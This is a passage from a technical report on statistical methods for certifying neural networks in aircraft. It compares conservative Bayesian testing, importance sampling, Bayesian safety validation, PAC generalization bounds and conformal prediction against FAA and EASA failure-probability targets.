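Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, considered their basic message still valid after 20 years. They complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. They also objected to people using their argument to defend DO-178B's lack of failure rates, because being unable to demonstrate a rate does not show that the standard's other methods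 achieve it.

### Using only the knowledge an assessor can defend

The shape of a prior can affect the result as much as the test data, especially when the tests produce no failures. An assessor may have good grounds for one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁸", but not for a curve that assigns a probability to every possible rate. Choosing a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions.

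Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior that agrees with the assessor's statement and using the one that gives the least favorable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to self-driving cars, including cases with a few failures. They worked with failures per mile. For small hourly rates and a failure-free test, their theorem becomes

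confidence = θ·e^(−εT) ÷ (θ·e^(−εT) + (1 − θ)·e^(−λT))

Here λ is the target, ε is a stricter rate the developers aimed for, θ is the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the system achieves ε, and T is the number of failure-free hours. In the least favorable prior, the system's rate is either exactly ε or just above λ. Of the rates that miss the target, one just above λ is the hardest to rule out because it produces the fewest failures.

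Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the developers aimed for 10⁻⁸, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure of the target.

| Confidence in 10⁻⁸ before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 70% | 23 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs just over a quarter of the 30 million hours that the classical test takes. One who starts out 50% confident needs slightly more than the classical test, because the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions about whatever the assessor has not specified. The method therefore shortens testing most for assessors who were already almost sure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that it could make testing feasible for self-driving cars if confidence in their reliability is already relatively high.

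For the catastrophic target, all these figures are a hundred times larger. Starting at 90%, the assessor would need 830 million failure-free hours, or 55 years with the fleet of 5,000 airplanes.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Nobody can yet prove that the learned part of a self-driving car is correct. The 90% would therefore apply to the network, its monitor and its backup as a whole. It would also have to account for any doubt about whether the monitor detects the network's errors.

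The formula treats each hour as a separate trial, although successive landings at the same airport may succeed or fail for the same reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative inference without assuming independence. It finds that failures during testing can allow confidence in a reliability claim to keep growing toward certainty. A possible explanation is that an unbroken run of successes could come from tests that merely repeat one another, whereas a failure followed by more successes is evidence that they don't. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues work on the method.

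Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that claims based on incomplete records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. They consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing something dangerous. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor cannot tell whether the monitor allowed something dangerous four times or never. A log for the runway detector should therefore distinguish a missed runway from a misleading position, because the two can belong to different severity classes.

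Salako and Muhammad also point out that once a monitor has intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, however careful the logging. If an airplane abandons an approach because its monitor rejected the runway position, engineers have to reconstruct the rest of the landing from recorded data to decide whether the alarm was right. Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not account for mistakes in this reconstruction.

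Two earlier extensions they summarize could help with a neural network in service. One combines a gradual rollout with confidence bounds that tighten as safe operation accumulates. The other applies evidence from an old version to a new one if the assessor can justify assumptions about improvement. For a retrained network, that justification would have to account for any new errors, such as the mistakes at dusk described in the last section.

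### Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing

Random tests spend most of their time on easy cases. In importance sampling, testers deliberately choose difficult cases more often and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x in service and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x) ÷ q(x):

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

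where n is the number of tests and f(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Suppose one landing in 1,000 takes place in glare, a landing system fails on 10% of those landings, and it never fails otherwise. Its true failure probability is 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 random landings, testers would expect to see one failure, and they could easily see none or three. If they instead simulate half the landings in glare, they get about 500 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

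500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁴

with a statistical error of about 4%. Random sampling would need roughly five million landings for the same precision. The answer still depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which has to come from the definition of the operating domain.

The method can also give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose the system also fails in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on one in 10,000 landings without glare. The true failure probability is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The 5,000 simulated landings without glare have a 61% chance of including no haze, in which case the testers still calculate a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and an error of 4%. Their estimate is about half the true value, but their data don't show this.

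Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find likely paths to failure in a simulator. In a simulated landing, the program might add a gust of wind at one moment and a sensor error at the next. It receives a higher reward if the sequence ends in failure and if each step was fairly likely. The result shows designers a plausible way the landing could go wrong, which helps them fix the system, but it does not give them a failure probability.

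Durand and colleagues note that adaptive stress testing works only for systems that make a sequence of decisions, and that nobody had extended it to models that process single images. It would therefore suit the complete landing system better than the runway detector alone. In the complete system, an error in the estimated position moves the airplane and changes the next image, so the order of events matters.

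### Bayesian safety validation

Durand and colleagues estimated their detector's failure probability with a method from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Robert Moss and colleagues at Stanford University and Xwing. The method works without access to the network's weights. It uses a surrogate model, a simpler statistical model that makes predictions for untested images and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

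In the runway experiment, the flight simulator X-Plane produced images for descent angles from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Angles near 3 degrees and short distances counted as the most likely. A failure meant that the detector missed the runway. In each round, the program chose three new points by different rules:

- **Exploration:** it chose the point where the surrogate was least certain, with a preference for likely landings. This preference weakened over time, so that the program eventually searched unlikely areas as well.
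- **Boundary refinement:** it chose a point near the predicted border between failure and success, to locate the border more precisely.
- **Failure sampling:** it drew a random point from the area where the surrogate predicted failures, again with a preference for likely landings.

After 333 rounds the program had tested 999 images and found 571 failures. Random sampling would have found about six. The high count shows how well the search found failures, not how often the detector fails in service. To estimate that, the researchers used the surrogate's predictions for a grid of 500 angles and 500 distances:

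P(failure) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) · g(xᵢ) ÷ Σ p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the likelihood of grid point i, and g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure there and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per image, and it had stabilized after just over 400 images.

On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were all within 1% of the true value with 999 tests. On the first problem, four simpler ways of choosing the test points gave errors of between 26% and 58%, and plain random sampling produced no estimate from 252,500 samples. The method clearly needs few tests when failures form a few compact regions and the input has only two dimensions.

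Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that engineers were using the method, alongside DO-178C procedures, to supplement the FAA certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Xwing, which was developing such an aircraft, funded the research. Neither this paper nor the one by Durand and colleagues reports what the FAA thought of the evidence, so they don't show whether it accepted the method.

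The two papers also report the same estimate, 5.8 × 10⁻³, for different calculations. Durand and colleagues stopped after 33 rounds instead of 333. They also assumed that descent angles vary less and distances vary more. These different assumptions should normally change the estimate, and neither paper explains why they did not.

### Failure regions that the search never finds

The surrogate is based on the assumption that nearby points behave similarly. If the program has found no failures in an area, it may predict that there are none and leave the area out of the estimate. In one of the researchers' experiments, an artificial problem had two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other, and the program could run only 90 tests. The estimate was wrong by 3.6% on average with all three rules. It was wrong by 94% with boundary refinement alone, because the program can keep refining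 the border of one region without looking for another.

The researchers could calculate these errors because they had designed the problem. Nobody knows the right answer for a real runway detector, and an estimate may settle simply because the program has stopped finding anything new.

Neural networks can behave differently at nearby points, as in the isolated glitches that EASA and Daedalean described. Suppose the detector failed at descent angles in a band 0.01 degrees wide, close to 3 degrees. The band could fit between two neighboring angles on the grid, but under the experiment's assumptions it would contain about 0.8% of all images, more than the estimated failure probability. Such a band may be unlikely, but the 999 tests don't rule it out.

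Failures can also depend on conditions that the search does not vary. The runway experiment varied only angle and distance, so the estimate does not account for a low sun or worn runway markings. The researchers suggest adding the bank angle, time of day, weather and different airports. But a grid with 500 values for each of six parameters would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points, so they expect to need other sampling methods with more parameters.

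A team can also run random tests that ignore the surrogate, to limit how probable the failures missed by the guided search could be. If 30,000 independently chosen simulated approaches produce no failure, the failure probability in the simulator is below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the failure regions. The guided search is still better at finding weaknesses to repair. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ with random tests would again take three billion approaches.

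### The gap between simulator and aircraft

Even a perfect search measures only how the network performs in the simulator. If real glare is stronger than simulated glare, or the real camera has a scratched lens, the network may fail on landings it handled well in simulation. A network can also fail in simulation on landings it would handle well in reality. Durand and colleagues trained theirs mostly on real photographs, so some of its failures in X-Plane may occur because the images look artificial.

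Both papers propose checking the simulator with flight tests. Engineers would fly some of the points that the program selected and compare the network's outputs in flight with its outputs in simulation. They can fly only the safe points, which excludes some of the steepest approaches and worst weather.

The number of comparisons matters as well. The real failure probability can be no higher than

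P(failure in simulation) + P(success in simulation but failure in reality)

If the simulator and the aircraft agree on 300 independent approaches, the second term, the probability that an approach succeeds in simulation but fails in reality, is below 1% with 95% confidence. That bound is a hundred times larger than a budget of 10⁻⁴ per approach. To lower it to 10⁻⁴, the team needs 30,000 approaches with no such failures, and it could use the same 30,000 flights to test the budget directly. Simulation therefore saves flight tests only if engineers have other grounds for trusting the simulator, such as separate measurements of how accurately it reproduces the camera, the light and the runway surface.

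A fleet that uses the network for advice could provide many of these comparisons. At 200,000 landings a year, it would record 30,000 in about two months, and engineers could recreate each landing in the simulator. A full year of agreement would reduce the possible gap to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per landing, which is close to the target for a major condition but 150 times too high for a hazardous one.

Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review had already noted that faster computers made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment was trustworthy, including the program that decides whether each answer is right. If that program and the network share a labeling error, more tests will not reveal it.

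## Generalization bounds as evidence

If a network misses 5 of 50 test signs, its measured miss rate is 10%, but its true rate could well be 15%. A generalization bound is a calculated upper limit on the true rate. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it by a margin ε and a small probability δ:

Pr(true error ≤ measured error + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability applies to the collection of the data. If a team collected data in the same way many times and calculated a bound each time, the bound would be below the true error in at most a fraction δ of cases. Researchers also call these PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) presents them as a possible aid to certification, because good test results alone do not ensure that a network will work well enough in service.

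### Bounds from a separate test set

The simplest bound uses test images that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, gives the number of independent images needed:

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai used this formula for his sign detector. For the margin he took half the gap between his two miss-rate limits, 0.1 and 0.124, so ε = 0.012, and he chose δ = 10⁻³:

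n = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

Halving the margin quadruples the number of images needed. A margin of 10⁻⁹ needs about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ images. A camera taking ten images per second would collect that many in 12 billion years.

Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it makes no use of the fact that rare errors vary little from one sample to another. Pai calls his sample size pessimistic and suggests that other methods could reduce it. The exact binomial bound is one such method. If the network makes k errors in n tests, the limit is the value of p that solves

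Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, for i from 0 to k

At any higher error rate, a result this good would have a probability below δ. For Pai's margin, this bound needs about 6,500 images instead of 26,393. If the network makes no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ p ≈ 6.9 ÷ p

for δ = 10⁻³. This is the same calculation as for failure-free hours, but with 99.9% confidence instead of 95%.

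| Error rate to rule out | Samples by Hoeffding | Samples by the exact bound, without one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.8 million | 6,900 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 690,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 69 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 billion |

A single error raises the last figure to 9.2 billion. At 10⁻⁹, the exact bound reduces the number of samples required by a factor of more than 500 million, but that number is still far beyond any test program.

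### Bounds over a class of models

Images set aside for testing cannot be used to train the network, so developers would like a guarantee based on the training images themselves. Low training error does not guarantee that a network will generalize. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a network's training so that images of the same class no longer lay close together in its internal representation. The network still classified every training image correctly but no longer generalized to new ones.

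The difficulty already arises when a team tests 100 networks on the same images and keeps the best, because the winner may have been lucky. The team can allow for this by dividing δ by 100, which raises Pai's sample from 26,393 to about 42,400. Training selects from far more candidates. If it could produce any of M different functions, the margin becomes

ε = √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n)]

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. With a million training images, the margin is 3.3, or 330 percentage points. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it exceeds 100%, since no error rate can be higher than that.

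Pai suggests that his formula could also give a sample size for the training data. But the formula has no term for M, so it is valid only for images that did not influence the choice of network.

Other bounds replace ln M with a different measure of complexity. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. As a rule of thumb, these bounds need about as many examples as the number of weights divided by the permitted error. For a million weights and an error of 10⁻⁹, that is about 10¹⁵ examples. Bazinet and colleagues say VC bounds for deep networks are either impossible to compute or vacuous. They report that bounds based on the size of the weights are generally vacuous too, and sometimes rank networks in the wrong order.

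### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

A network with a million weights may behave almost the same after heavy compression. If a file of b bits is enough to describe it, in a format fixed before training, the margin is

ε = √[(b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n)]

For a network compressed to 10,000 bits and trained on a million images, the bound allows the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by up to 5.9 percentage points. The bound applies only to the compressed network, so the team must either install that version or show that the original behaves like it.

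Sample compression uses the data instead of the weights. Suppose the training method would produce the same network from only k of the n training images. The other m = n − k images then serve as a kind of test set, with an allowance for the many ways of choosing the k images:

ε = √[(ln C(n, k) + 2 ln(k + 1) + ln(π²/6) + ln(2√m/δ)) ÷ (2m)]

If 1,000 of a million images are enough, the margin is 6.3 percentage points.

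PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a whole distribution of networks. Before seeing the training data, the developers choose a prior distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, usually a cloud around the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the second distribution has moved from the first, and a larger move increases the bound. Bazinet and colleagues use this version:

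ε = √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) ÷ (2n)]

A sharper version is better suited to rare errors. When the training error is zero, it limits the true error to approximately

(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) ÷ n

With a million images and a KL of zero, the bound is 14.5 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. No real project could achieve even this, because a KL of zero means training changed nothing, so the prior must already have made no errors. With a KL of 1,000, the bound rises to about 10⁻³.

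| Bound, with a million examples, no errors and δ = 10⁻³ | Upper limit on the true error |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial, separate test set | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PAC-Bayes, sharper version, KL = 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PAC-Bayes, sharper version, KL = 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| Hoeffding, separate test set | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| PAC-Bayes, square-root version, KL = 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Compression to 10,000 bits | 5.9 × 10⁻² |
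| Sample compression to 1,000 images | 6.3 × 10⁻² |
| All settings of a million 32-bit weights | Vacuous |

To reach 10⁻⁹ with a KL of zero, the sharper PAC-Bayes bound needs about 19 billion examples, nearly three times as many as the exact binomial bound. It also covers the average error of networks drawn at random from a probability distribution, while an aircraft would carry one network with fixed weights.

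### The tightest published results

Researchers have recently found ways to certify the fixed network itself. Bazinet and colleagues first certify a simpler substitute, for example by compression, and then measure how often the two models give different answers:

error of the network ≤ error of the substitute + rate of disagreement

Counting disagreements doesn't require labeled images, which would suit an airline with many recordings and few labels. But the same statistics apply to a disagreement rate as to an error rate, so showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take 6.9 billion independent images with no disagreements.

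Göring and colleagues use a substitute that needs no training of its own. It compares a new image with the training images using the network's internal representations, and picks the most common label among the closest few. They train five versions of the network, each on four fifths of the data, and use the remaining fifth to measure how often the substitute is wrong and how often it disagrees with that version. On additional, unlabeled images, they measure how often that version disagrees with the final network, which is trained on all the data. The final network's error rate can't exceed the sum of these three rates, so they bound it by summing an upper limit for each.

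When they used the internal representation of an existing network, DINOv2, they certified only the simple classifier built on it and needed only the first bound. The table shows some of the lowest bounds for standard image datasets, all at δ = 0.05.

| Classifier | Images | Certified limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on DINOv2 | CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 1.4% |
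| Simple classifier on DINOv2 | ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 23.1% |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | MNIST, handwritten digits | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 44.6% |

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports an error bound of 8.78% for a network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.82%. A traditional PAC-Bayes bound for the same network was 946.8%. The new bound does not depend on the number of weights, whereas the traditional kind became vacuous at around 100,000 weights.

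These results are progress for a field whose bounds used to be vacuous for almost every deep network, but as evidence about an aircraft they are weaker than an ordinary test. The 1.4% limit comes from about 10,000 held-out images, on which the classifier was wrong 0.9% of the time. For a classifier chosen in advance, the exact binomial bound would be about 1.1%. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the limit exceeded the test error by at least 8 percentage points. An exact bound using the labels of the 10,000 test images would have been within about half a percentage point of the test error.

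The more elaborate bounds help explain why networks generalize, and they may be useful when labels are scarce. A manufacturer that can afford labeled test images has little reason to use these bounds.

### What EASA and Daedalean proposed

EASA and Daedalean examined such guarantees in two joint projects, which ended in March 2020 and May 2021. EASA called the first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a major step toward defining learning assurance. In its slides for the *VTOL Symposium 2020*, EASA described the generalization guarantee as "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. It also concluded that traditional safety assessment could accommodate neural networks with some adaptations.

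In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a later edition of the 2021 report, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) place the guarantee after training. The team evaluates the selected network on a test set, calculates performance guarantees and passes them to the safety assessment. They allow a team to evaluate several networks on the test set, but only under careful control, because repeated use can invalidate the guarantee.

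The guarantee may no longer apply once engineers have converted the network for the aircraft's computer. One solution is to compare the original network with the installed one. If they agree on 690,000 independent images, then by the formula for disagreement, the conversion has added no more than 10⁻⁵ to the error rate, with 99.9% confidence (δ = 10⁻³).

Cima and colleagues expected the statistical analysis, possibly combined with simulation, to give detailed probabilities for the different ways a network can fail. The fault tree could then use these probabilities, adjusted for the effects of monitors and tracking filters. This was a proposal for how to organize the evidence. The report was not binding on EASA, and the agency said the first project had relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case.

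### Dependent samples and changing conditions

All these bounds assume independent samples, but images from the same approach are not independent. Suppose a million images come from 833 approaches, and the network gets either all or none of the images in each approach right. If the test finds no errors, the exact upper limit on the error rate rises from 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.3 × 10⁻³. A team can keep the bound valid by treating each approach as one sample.

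The bounds also assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. Cima and colleagues call this assumption crucial and consider an incomplete description of the operating conditions one of the most common problems in practical machine learning. They retell a well-known story about a tank detector that had learned to recognize the time of day, because the photographs with tanks were taken at a different time from those without. A test set with the same flaw would have given the detector an excellent bound. In one of their own examples, an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter after training on images of a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mast.

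The effect of a changed distribution has a simple limit:

error in service ≤ error under test conditions + d

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of inputs. If a new kind of haze appears on one approach in 10,000, d can be 10⁻⁴, ten times the target for a major failure condition. To support a target of 10⁻⁹ this way, a team would have to know the distribution of the network's inputs to within one part in a billion.

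Engineers can look for such changes, but they can't rule them out. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical comparisons. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a few properties, such as brightness and contrast. If these have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but the images may still differ in some other way even when these properties match. Correcting the brightness does not solve the problem, since a dark image brightened by software may contain less detail than one taken in good light.

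ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images for the same 1,000 classes, shows how large the effect could be. The simple classifier based on DINOv2 was wrong on 20.9% of the ImageNet images and 37.5% of the newer ones, although part of the increase may come from having fewer images for comparison. Göring and colleagues conclude that their certificate extends to a changed distribution, but they calculated a new limit of 43% from the newer images. The original limit of 23.1% was far below the classifier's error rate on those images.

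### Averages and worst cases

A network can meet a bound on its average error and still fail every time in a particular condition. The bound can still be defended as evidence because the FAA's target is also an average, and because a team can calculate a separate bound for each condition it knows about.

Separate bounds require more data. To show an error rate below 10⁻³ in each of ten conditions, with a total δ of 10⁻³, the team has to use δ = 10⁻⁴ for each. It then needs about 9,200 error-free samples per condition, or 92,000 in total, compared with 6,900 for a single bound on the average. Collecting 9,200 samples per condition is feasible for common conditions.

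### What δ means beside a probability target

A target of 10⁻⁹ is a probability for each hour of flight, whereas a δ of 10⁻³ is a probability for the test program, which happens once. If the test images happen to be misleadingly easy, every airplane with that network has a higher failure rate than its manufacturer believes, for as long as the network is in service.

One objection is that the team should add δ, the probability that the bound is wrong, to the bound on the failure probability. A δ of one in a thousand would then make a target of one in a billion meaningless. Part of the answer is that reducing δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ only triples the number of error-free tests needed for the catastrophic target, from 6.9 billion to 20.7 billion.

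Adding the numbers also assumes that when a bound is wrong, the network always fails. In fact, a much worse network would almost never pass the test. A network with an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 6.9 billion tests without an error, and one with a rate of 10⁻⁸ has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰. For any error rate p, the probability that a network passes n tests and then fails on the next input is

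p · (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.37 ÷ n

For 6.9 billion tests, this is at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The objection therefore greatly exaggerates the risk from an unlucky sample.

Pai chose a δ of 10⁻³ to match the order of magnitude of his safety target. The two don't need to match, because δ applies to a test program and the target applies to flights. He could have used a δ of 10⁻⁶ with about 50,400 samples, less than twice as many as 10⁻³ requires.

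The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and represent real operations. The more serious risk is that this assumption is wrong, and δ does not include that risk. If an assessor puts it at 1%, neither reducing δ to 10⁻⁹ nor collecting more data from the same source lowers it.

### Where a bound could carry weight

For a minor failure condition, a bound from a separate test set could be the main numerical evidence. With one independent sample per approach, a team needs 6,900 error-free approaches, and rules that combine several images can make the task easier. Pai's confirmation rule, for example, allows a miss rate of 12.4% per image, which happens to equal the best certified limit for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. But the FAA requires no calculation for minor conditions, where bounds are easiest to obtain. Bounds would be more useful to EASA, which wants manufacturers to measure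 a network's performance in every severity class.

For a major condition, a bound could be useful evidence if the manufacturer has either a large fleet or a good monitor. The advisory fleet in the earlier example would take about three and a half years to collect the 690,000 approaches needed. If an independent monitor catches nine out of ten network failures, the network's allowed failure probability rises to 10⁻⁴, and the fleet can collect the 69,000 approaches then needed in about four months. The team must also demonstrate that the monitor catches that share of failures, which requires it to catch 66 independent network failures in a row.

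A generalization bound can't practically show that a network meets the target for the hazardous class, even when the architecture provides considerable protection. In the earlier fault tree, a safeguard that failed one time in a hundred left the network a failure budget of 2 × 10⁻⁶. An exact bound at that level requires 3.5 million error-free approaches, which would take the same fleet 17 years. For a catastrophic condition, a bound could at most support one part of a design in which other equipment provides nearly all the protection.

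## Conformal prediction as evidence

A generalization bound puts an upper limit on how often a network's answer is wrong. Conformal prediction instead replaces the answer with a set of answers, or with an interval around a number, large enough to contain the true answer with a chosen long-run frequency. For example, a landing system might report a height between 50 and 70 meters above the runway instead of a height of 60 meters. The method works with any trained network and needs no access to its weights.

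### From errors to an interval

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a widely used version called split conformal prediction. For a network that estimates height from a camera image, it has four steps:

1. The team trains the network on one set of data and keeps a second set, the calibration set, separate.
2. It runs the network on the n calibration examples and gives each a score, in this case the size of the error in meters.
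3. It chooses α, the share of misses it will tolerate, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new image, the system outputs the network's answer plus or minus q.

Suppose the calibration set has 19 images, each from a different approach, with these errors in meters:

0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8, 5.5, 6.1, 7.0, 8.3, 9.6, 14.2

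For α = 0.1, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is 9.6 meters. If the network estimates a height of 60 meters, the system outputs an interval from 50.4 to 69.6 meters. The error on this twentieth approach is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. It exceeds q only if it takes one of the last two places, which has a 10% probability.

For a network that classifies signs by type, the score could be 1 minus the network's confidence in the right type. The system then outputs every type whose score is no higher than q. The output may be "No Entry" alone for an easy image and several types for a hard one.

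### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee holds if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. The guaranteed probability is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected and all the inputs that might come next.

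A network that guessed heights at random would get the same coverage as a good one, but with much wider intervals. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence of the network's quality, and the team has to report the interval width as well.

Successive images from one approach are not exchangeable with images from another. The team can avoid this problem by giving each approach a single score, its largest error. The interval then contains the true height throughout a new approach with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is already per approach, so the team doesn't need to convert it from a rate per image.

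### A billion calibration points

With 19 examples and α = 0.01, the position in the list is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, rounded up to 20, but there is no twentieth score. Barber and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in this case. A finite interval requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The table applies this to the FAA's limits, using one score per approach and the advisory fleet from earlier sections, which makes 200,000 landings a year.

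| Severity class | α per approach | Smallest calibration set | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 999 | 2 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | 6 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | About 10 million | 50 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | About 1 billion | 5,000 years |

With fewer examples, the interval has to include every possible height. It is then always right and of no use to the airplane.

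Even the smallest sufficient set may give an interval too wide to be useful, because q is then the largest error in the set. Suppose the system also needs an interval for its sideways position, and on one of 99,999 approaches the network mistook a road 300 meters away for the runway. Every later interval would extend 300 meters to each side.

Classification has a similar limit. Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023), in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, tested conformal prediction on ImageNet with leading classifiers and concluded that it failed to deliver the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. They connected the prediction sets to top-k accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the k classes the network scores highest. If the right class is among the top five on 98% of images, for example, sets of those five classes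 can't have coverage above 98%, and higher coverage requires larger sets.

### One threshold for a whole fleet

A manufacturer calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every airplane, so the average coverage over other calibration sets gives little assurance about that threshold. In the example with 19 errors, there can be a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 90%, and an 8% chance that it is below 80%.

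These figures come from a theorem by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, which Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, restate. The probability that the sets miss more than a share E of new cases is at most

δ = Σ C(n, j) · Eʲ · (1 − E)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to J

where J is α(n + 1) − 1, rounded down. Duchi, a statistician at Stanford University, gives further arguments that split conformal prediction comes close to the desired coverage with high probability for a single calibration set. For moderate targets the difference is indeed small. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.1, the true coverage will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of 90%.

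At the aviation target of α = 10⁻⁹, with the minimum of a billion examples, J is zero and the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10⁻⁹ can be 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 3 billion examples, the same number as the failure-free test in an earlier section. Reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9 billion, the same as the exact binomial bound. The numbers agree because the calculation is the same, with "error larger than q" in place of "failure". Conformal prediction therefore saves no data if the team wants confidence in the particular threshold it installs.

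Coppola and Mazo also warn against using coverage as a bound on a system's failure probability. They criticize work such as *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), which derives a lower bound on a controller's safety from conformal calibration. In their example, the score is 1 for an unsafe outcome and 0 for a safe one, so the prediction set is either "safe" or "safe or unsafe". Suppose 30% of outcomes are unsafe, the team wants 90% coverage, and it calibrates on only two cases with a very loose threshold. In 91% of calibrations the method outputs "safe", which is right only 70% of the time. In the other 9% it outputs "safe or unsafe", which reaches the desired coverage only because it includes every possible outcome.

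Vovk's theorem still holds, because for so small a sample it guarantees the desired coverage in only 1% of calibrations. The theorem describes how often the prediction sets are adequate, not how often the system is unsafe. The team must also fix α and E before it sees the calibration data. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial confidence intervals for safety certification. *Single-Valued Risk Estimation for Segmentation and Regression Software with Dependent Data* (2025) proposes another input for a fault tree, a single upper bound on the probability of failure per demand that allows for dependent data.

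### Coverage in fog

A conformal prediction interval can have the stated coverage on average and still fail in fog. If 5% of approaches take place in fog, and the interval contains the true height on none of those and on 94.8% of the others, its overall coverage is 90%. An automatic landing system for fog usually has to meet its target in fog, so average coverage would not be enough.

Ideally, the coverage would be at least 1 − α for each individual input. Barber and colleagues explain that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Any method that did so for every possible distribution would have to produce intervals of infinite average length whenever the inputs vary continuously. A calibration set almost never contains an image identical to the new one, and without assumptions, the network's errors on other images give no information about its error on the new one, because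 the errors could jump at exactly that point.

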